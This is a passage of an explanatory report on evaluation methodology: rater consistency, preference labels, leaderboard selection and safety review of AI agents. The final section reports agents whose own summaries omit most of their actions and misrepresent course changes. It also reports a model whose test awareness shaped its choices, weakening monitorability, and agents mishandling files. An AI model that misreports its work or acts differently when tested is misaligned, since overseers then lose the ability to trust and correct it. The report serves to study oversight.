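Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't simply remember their answer. This is inexpensive. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats before judging an individual rater, but even 20 is too few for a reliable estimate. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily match anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 answers, so it is safer to pool the repeats and describe the whole group.

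The direction of the changes matters as well as the number. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one rater changed the labels on seven hidden repeats, three to "annoying" and four away from it, which is consistent with noise. Seven changes in one direction would have suggested that the rater's standard had drifted.

It is also best to change one thing at a time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a small check in which raters scored the similarity of two texts again after a long delay, with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the quality they were scoring. Because the scores held up, combining the delay with the reversal did little harm. If they hadn't, it would have been impossible to tell whether the delay or the reversal was responsible.

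Rewording a question without changing its meaning is harder than it looks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a substitute for "Is this response helpful?", but reject a version of an accuracy question that adds "and complete". They also accept "dangerous" for "harmful", which is doubtful because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. A rater could understand both wordings correctly and still score the insult differently under each.

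Kern and colleagues' experiment on tweets is a good model for the interface test because it randomly assigned each person one screen to use throughout. The majority verdicts on hate speech agreed only moderately between screens (0.48 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two separate groups using the same screen would also have disagreed sometimes. It would have helped to include two such groups, because without them it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from the screens.

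### Whether there was a preference to measure

When a rater gives two different answers to the same question, the remedy depends on why. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view but has to click something. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is the kind Slovic described, which the rater forms while answering. They would improve the question.
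- A *measurement artefact* comes from a failure in the task, such as a rater who didn't read the answer. They would fix the task or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* holds up over time and across wordings, and is fit for training.

Their diagnostics are the repeat, rewording and flip tests, plus a check on whether a rater's answers to related questions fit together. All four can miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". Detecting this requires interviews or a comparison of how different groups use the scale.

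To try out the scheme, they took 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. For example, one rater gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one day and evasive on another. Another case involved a reply that only repeated the user's question, which the same rater scored 47 one time and 1 another.

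These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that 57% of all preference labels reflect no preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking, and that a very unstable preference would look the same in the data as a non-attitude.

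The evidence on wording has a different weakness. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that were judged equivalent, and in 16.7% of comparisons the same rater's harm scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. But a single researcher made the judgement that the prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have taken "maximise power" for an engineering question. PluriHarms also didn't have raters score the same prompt twice, so part of the 16.7% could be ordinary inconsistency.

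Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect in their own survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. Only one pair showed a statistically significant shift. The average shift was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with their report that only about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on equivalent prompts. The survey is a reasonable pilot for an experiment that should be run with more participants and prompts.

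### Whether filtering removes noise or minority views

When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm flipped, but details in their appendix make this figure less impressive.

The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so filtering out the less consistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine them, unless the analysis left some prompts out. The paper gives no figure for halves picked at random, which would also change some close verdicts.

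The researchers measured consistency by grouping the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of the same size. A rater who scores every privacy prompt about 80 and every finance prompt about 20 counts as consistent. A rater who scores serious privacy questions higher than mild ones counts as less consistent, even if they would give the same scores a month later. But Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) wrote the *PluriHarms* prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful and told raters to place each one on that range, so the second rater was following the instructions.

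The raters who counted as inconsistent were also more lenient, so dropping them makes the panel stricter. It is unclear whether this removes noise or a point of view. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. These traits and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation, but they suggest that some leniency is a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predict inconsistency, so dropping inconsistent raters probably wouldn't remove a whole demographic group, though it could still remove lenient people from every group.

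*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on filtering. It tested three common filters that judge raters by their labels, using two datasets in which earlier checks had already identified the spammers (19 of 123 raters in one and 40 of 207 in the other). The filters were most accurate when they removed only the worst-scoring 2–4% of raters. Dropping half the panel is ten times the limit of about 5%, beyond which the filters increasingly removed honest people who disagreed with the majority, and the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine raters.

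They also found that most spammers looked like other raters, and that the recognisable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. A rater who clicks "not harmful" on everything will therefore do better on a consistency test, which repeats items, than a thoughtful person who wavers on hard cases. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that tries to reduce noise while keeping disagreements between groups, because scores that treat the consensus as correct can discard valid minority labels.

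A safer policy is to exclude people for reasons that don't depend on their opinions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for instance, included pairs of identical texts. Any attentive rater should score these as fully similar, and raters did so in 46 of 48 judgments. An evaluator who wants to filter by consistency should publish the results with and without the filter.

### People who defend a choice they did not make

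Another way to test a judgment is to ask the rater to explain it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows why this is a weak test. In the study, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the study secretly swapped in the answer the person had rejected.

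People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. In the original experiments on choice blindness, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

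But the reasons people wrote show that 91% were not all taken in:

| What the written reason matched | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Neither, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the wrong answer, and over a third still described the original choice. Another nine participants didn't object during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The count of objections is strict, because a person who only criticised the answer on the page counted as not having noticed. AI models did the coding, though Wu had their sorting of the reasons checked by hand.

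These results don't show that the original choices were wrong, or even unstable, because Wu never asked people to choose again. He lists that test as future work. Ordinary labelling software also doesn't swap people's choices, often keeps both answers on the screen, and usually doesn't ask for a reason, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many labels in a training set are bad. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which may be more relevant, but that figure measures disagreement between people and is little evidence of whether one person would repeat a choice.

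The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence for a label, and that raters who confirm a record of their own answers may not catch a software fault. Wu cites a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where correcting the scores changed the winner in nearly half the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data months after the dataset's release.

Wu then tested 15 AI judges, none of them a leading model by the end of 2026. Each chose an answer and gave reasons, then was calmly told that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some were evidently checking their earlier text. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only a letter without reasons. Open disagreement swayed the models far more often than the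 false claim did. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added that he thought the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time, excluding two models for which a coding error had mixed the conditions. An evaluator who uses an AI judge should therefore keep their own opinion out of the prompt.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

In his last experiment, Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in 10% to 50% of about 160,000 training pairs, then trained two small reward models on the altered pairs. He measured the average gap between the rewards for the better and worse answers in unaltered test pairs. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this gap for one model, and swapping 33% halved it for the other. *Accuracy*, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, hardly changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with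 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

Wu presents this as damage that the usual check fails to detect, but much of it follows from the logistic formula. If answer A deserves to win with probability P, and a share s of labels is swapped at random, A wins in the data with probability

P′ = (1 − s)P + s(1 − P)

If P is 95% and s is one-sixth, P′ is 80%. The gap in reward falls by about half, from ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 to ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4. Most labels still favor A, so a reward model that fits them perfectly will rank the pair correctly. It will do so with lower confidence, which is appropriate because a sixth of the labels are false.

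Some of the damage from swapped labels is harder to dismiss. With only 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps did much more harm than swapping the 30% with the largest, and presentation also has the most influence on close pairs. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

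Wu also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers, and judged the picks with the clean model. The model trained on labels with half the winners swapped did no better than picking at random, though the scores it gave its own picks rose as it had more answers to choose from. Both results were inevitable, because such labels contain no information and adding more answers can't lower the highest score.

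Random label swaps weaken a ranking without reversing it, but a screen that always leads raters to favour bullet points can put the worse answer on top. High accuracy on the test labels doesn't rule this out, because developers usually collect them on the same screen as the training labels.

### AI raters depend on the design too

Evaluators can test a design on AI models before using it with people, since models can redo a whole task overnight, but *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, September 2026) shows why that can mislead. In the study, seven models labelled the 3,000 tweets from Kern's experiment under 12 designs. The models judged offensive language and hate speech separately or together (in either order), saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and either gave a confidence score or didn't.

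Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between runs of the same model and design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 with the majority of human raters. Models labeled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and design. Reiter and colleagues call variation from the choice of model and task design *instrument uncertainty*. For offensive language, sampling error alone gives a margin of ±1.5 percentage points, but including variation across runs, designs and models widens it to ±12.8.

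Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7. The tasks differed slightly, because people could tick one box and move on, while the models had to answer for each category. Results for people also differ between experiments. In a 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise, people marked 40% of tweets as offensive on a joint screen and 34–35% on separate ones, the reverse of what Kern's own team later found, so the direction of a design effect can evidently depend on details that nobody recorded.

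Batching also raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so testing one model gives little information about another. In a roughly like-for-like comparison, the models' estimates varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much between designs as people's did. The sample included no Claude or Gemini models, and the researchers kept the wording of the definitions fixed, so they may have missed further variation.

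They advise against using a model's stated confidence as a shortcut. Asking the model for its confidence changed its labels, raising the share of tweets it labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Its stated confidence also differed from its actual rate of agreement with a single human rater by an average of 16 to 22 points. The average gap was only 5 to 6 points when confidence was compared with how often the model agreed with itself under another design, so confidence may have some use for finding labels that change with the design.

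### How many raters an interface test needs

Suppose two answers tie on the current screen, and the evaluator wants to know whether a new screen would shift the result to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, each screen needs

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

independent comparisons. Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which sets the two error rates, 0.25 is the variance of a vote between evenly matched answers, and 0.05 is the shift.

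Labels from the same person are not independent, because a rater who likes bullet points will favor them throughout. Multiplying n by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)r, corrects for this, where m is the number of labels per rater and r is the correlation between one rater's labels. With 20 labels per rater and a modest correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the study needs nearly twice as many labels.

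| Labels per rater | Design effect | Labels per screen | Raters per screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 20 | 1.95 | about 3,060 | about 153 |
| 50 | 3.45 | about 5,420 | about 108 |
| 200 | 10.95 | about 17,200 | about 86 |

Collecting more labels from each rater cannot make up for having too few raters. At this correlation, one rater's labels provide at most as much information as 20 independent labels, so the test needs at least 79 raters per screen. Nine raters, the number per group in the driving-game experiment on question wording, provide at most the equivalent of 180 independent labels. Using the same items on both screens helps somewhat, because differences between items then largely cancel out.

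A small test that finds no difference between two screens doesn't rule out a large one. If two models tie on both screens, with 100 independent labels per screen, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in win rate between the screens runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points. With 1,570 labels per screen, the interval is still ±3.5 points, so the choice of screen could explain a model's 52 to 48 lead.

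### What to report

The evaluator should choose the alternative design before seeing any results, since otherwise it is easy to keep trying designs until one agrees. The published report should then include:

1. **The result under every design tried**, with the difference between designs and its interval. "No significant difference" is not enough.
2. **The number of raters as well as labels**, the number of labels per rater, and an interval that allows for clustering.
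3. **Agreement on repeats**, separately for unchanged, reworded and flipped items, with the direction of the changes.
4. **Exclusions**, with the reason for each and the result with everyone included.
5. **The full setup for AI raters**: model and version, prompt, batch size, temperature (the setting for randomness), whether the prompt asked for confidence, and the date.

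## Choosing which models are compared and which results are shown

A ranking can mislead even if every vote is honest and every screen is fair, because someone also decides which models enter, how often each one appears and which scores to publish. These decisions don't change any single judgment, so repeating or rewording the judgments won't reveal them. The best-documented case is Arena, a public voting leaderboard that was called Chatbot Arena or LMArena during most of the events below. It began in 2023 as a university project, and in January 2026 LMArena announced $150 million of investment.

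### From votes to a rating

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. The platform discards the vote if an answer reveals which model wrote it. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used to train reward models, to all the votes. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and the platform can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

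The published score is the formula's hidden reward on a different scale:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × reward ≈ 1000 + 174 × reward

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. Scores also contain chance error. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate that n votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000.

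### Testing in private and publishing one version

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a paper first released in April 2025, argues that Chatbot Arena let a few large developers test many versions of a model under code names and publish only the one they preferred. Eight of the 13 researchers who wrote it worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

To find the private versions, the researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, but only one to the start-up Reka and none to academic laboratories. These counts are approximate, because the models' answers can be wrong and the researchers could not identify 14 others this way. Because they never saw the private scores, they could show that Meta had the opportunity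 to pick its top scorer, but not that it did.

In March 2025, they tried the method themselves. Without telling the platform, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

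LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the paper left out the error ranges. It gives the identical copies' scores as 1069 (±27) and 1054 (about ±20), so chance could easily explain the gap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish only the higher score benefits from the gap even if it is due to chance. If each score has a standard error of 15 points, two identical copies will differ by 17 points on average.

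### What the best of ten is worth

Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model and publishes only the best score. The model's true score is 1200, and each measurement has a standard error of 15 points. Each score has a 93.3% chance of falling below 1222.5. The chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so the best score will be at least 22.5 points too high about half the time. On average, it will be about 23 points too high (1.54 standard errors). With that excess, the published model would appear to beat an equally good rival 53% of the time.

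| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best score, standard error 15 (about 540 votes each) | Average excess, standard error 6.3 (3,000 votes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 17 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 | 10 |
| 27 | 30 | 13 |
| 50 | 34 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues hardly disagree with LMArena about the size of the excess for identical copies. LMArena's simulation of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gave an excess of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. An appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 for the same case, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the excess when there are few copies.

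The paper's much larger figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, comes from a different calculation. Singh and colleagues drew each version's *true* score from a bell curve centred on 1200 and took the highest. This simulation has no votes, so it has no voting error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, points out that the result depends entirely on how much the versions differ. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires their true scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. The paper's appendix is inconsistent with this, as it gives a gain of 50 points from 20 versions for the same graph, which would require a standard deviation of only about 27.

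In real testing, measured scores reflect both real differences between versions and voting error. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the voting error is still 15, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25. The highest-scoring of ten versions will then score, on average, 38.5 points above the developer's typical version. Real differences account for 20²/25², or 64%, of that lead, so the chosen version is about 24.6 points better than the typical one and its score is about 13.9 points too high.

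New votes can remove the second part. If a score that is 23 points too high is based on 540 votes, adding 2,000 votes from new visitors cuts the expected excess to about 5 points, and discarding the old votes cuts it to zero. But new votes won't remove the 24.6 points, because the chosen version really does win more often.

LMArena considers it harmless for developers to test many versions of a model and choose the best, because it sees helping them do so as a benchmark's job. It also tells visitors that companies would otherwise do this testing behind closed doors. This defence is reasonable if the public gets the winning version and every developer has the same chance to choose. A developer that submits one version against a rival's ten can rank lower even if its models are better on average. The winning version is also only the best at getting votes from Arena's visitors, who like long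 answers and cheerful ones.

Whether every developer had the same chance is disputed. LMArena replied that anyone could submit as many versions as the platform had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere had submitted none before the researchers began their experiments. LMArena also pointed to its public rules on unreleased models, which date from March 2024 and limit the leaderboard to models that the public can use (LMSYS, 2024). But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a later version of the rules would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, so a small laboratory could have read the existing rules without learning that this was allowed.

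### How often each model appears

The platform also decides how often to show each model. In the contests that Singh and colleagues sampled in early 2025, one OpenAI model appeared in 34 of 100 on one day, and an unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of 152 on another. The highest daily share for any model from Allen AI, a non-profit laboratory, was 6 of 175. These are peaks from small samples, so they exaggerate the usual gap. LMArena says it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

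Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it. It also brings the developer more data, because the platform sends each prompt to both models being compared. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data with different shares of Arena conversations. The copy trained without any won 23.5% of contests against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra data did not improve performance there. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not visitors, had decided the contests. The result is decent evidence that Arena data helps with questions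 like Arena's, but it doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

Removing a model can bias the scores of those that remain if visitors' questions change. In another simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. Early contests were mostly of the first kind and later ones mostly of the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, B kept its early wins over D and avoided the later losses, and the final order of the four models changed. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows only that this can happen. But Arena's questions do change. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

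Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing on the platform by spring 2025, though it officially listed 47 as retired. They stress that this affected open models most, but the difference is modest. It affected about 88% of models with downloadable weights, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

### The Llama 4 entry

When Llama 4 Maverick was released on April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry. LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain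 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, features that style control tries to adjust for. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

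In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not explain that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is useful, but he may not have had close knowledge of the work, since The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

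Visitors probably did prefer the experimental version. The ranking misled people because they got a different version, which could have happened even if every vote was honest and the score wasn't due to luck.

### The rules now

Arena has tightened its rules since then, mostly for models that are already public. As of late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score. A developer may also show a model on Arena shortly before its full release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical and release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

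Private testing remains. The table compares the policy with the five changes that Singh and colleagues asked for.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private ones | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
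| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire models for reasons such as age, or because cheaper ones are better |
| Show the pairs whose ranking is least certain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. This can correct for how often two models were compared, but not for the votes a retired model is missing on newer questions.

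If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. The 2025 reply promised this only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, but it specified 2,000 votes. The current policy covers all developers but doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the private votes still count afterwards.

Small changes to the rules can also matter. The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed developers to choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) when a public model was tested. The October version omits the sentence allowing this, so it is unclear whether they still can.

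### What to ask about a ranking

A model's lead is hard to interpret without knowing how many versions the developer tested. If it tested 27 and each received about 540 votes, luck alone could add 30 points to the best score, so a smaller lead is weak evidence until new votes confirm it. The published error range doesn't account for this. Arena's *Ranking Method* describes a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold given every model's confidence interval, which is more informative than a single rank. But an ordinary interval assumes that nobody picked the score for being high. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten identical copies, its 95% interval lies entirely above the true score about 22% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

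On Arena, a developer can withdraw a score before a model's release, but not once the test of a public model has begun. Often no such cutoff applies to the benchmark tables in a developer's own announcement, and an outside auditor's contract may also limit what it can publish. Readers who cannot learn what was left out should treat the published figure as the best of an unknown number of results.

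To check whether the tested model is the one on offer, a reader can start with the exact version name, then compare the system prompt and the test date. It also helps to try a few of the published prompts on the product itself. If the leaderboard answers are long and full of emoji and the product's are short and plain, the score probably comes from a different model.

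## Reviewing safety evidence through summaries, approval screens and AI help

Readers can ignore a leaderboard score they doubt, but someone doing a safety review has to approve or refuse. Programmers who use *coding agents*, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own, may make that decision dozens or hundreds of times a day. A developer's leadership makes it far less often, when a new model is ready for release. Neither can read all the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to a single danger, that a model might act against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings.

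Someone therefore chooses what the reviewer sees first and what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Nearly all the experiments on these choices involve the actions of AI agents, so we can only infer how their results apply to decisions about releasing a model.

### The full record, a summary or just the next step

Approval screens usually show only the agent's next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this can hide. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user could spot the problem only from the file's history.

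The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person approved or refused 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
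| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's instruction and combined the relevant events in one statement, which began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and linked to the supporting log entries. The reviewer had to decide whether those events broke the instruction.

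Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen cut forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 460 independent decisions per screen, but the study had only 120, from 20 people.

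One sentence may also be too little to explain a long chain of events. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions on each screen. Participants also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software meant to produce these statements detected 89.2% of violations, so in real use about one in ten violations would reach the reviewer without a warning.

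A good summary can make people faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and lists its steps. In the first study, participants found the full list tedious and missed small errors. One believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when it had added two.

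The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements. A final design, which set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy. People who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

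Watching the agent live instead is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the changing screen, and they often missed actions.

### Who writes the summary

When a coding agent finishes a task, the programmer usually reads a message the agent wrote about its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the automatic logs of 5,851 real sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one in eleven actions. A language model given only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the types of action.

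A summary should leave out most actions, because reviewers don't need to know every file an agent opened. But the messages were just as incomplete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader can't tell from the level of detail that something went wrong. The messages also matched the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. A reviewer who relies on them may therefore be least well informed when the agent has changed course.

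Having another AI check the message might not solve this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a small Claude model whether the log supported particular claims. Of 99 claims that a human coder also checked, the model accepted 66 and the coder accepted 36. They had chosen these claims to cover different verdicts, so the figures don't give an overall error rate. But the gap was large enough that they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

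In a release review, the developer's staff usually write the summary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. The three reviewers, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe their review as relatively lightweight. Experts can find weak steps in an argument this way, but they can't find a worrying test result that the report omits. Anthropic's report and its system card each include a review by Claude.

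Even a complete record may mislead reviewers, because recent models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice it made. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

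### How many requests arrive, and what happens by default

People who receive many permission requests tend to stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too.

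In a more worrying controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

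Anthropic also tested the commands with *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, including all but six of those that people had refused. Stopping every command that either people or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

This is good evidence that routine prompts are a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show how much better the classifier is. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the test. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier blocked 1% of the harmless ones, it would block about 11 harmless commands for every dangerous one it caught.

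After these tests, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, though users can still choose another mode. Users tend to keep defaults, so this decision probably affects more sessions than improving a prompt's wording would. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the comparison that supported the change. But users had already been moving away from manual review, and about 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

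*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. Some reports involved both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions.

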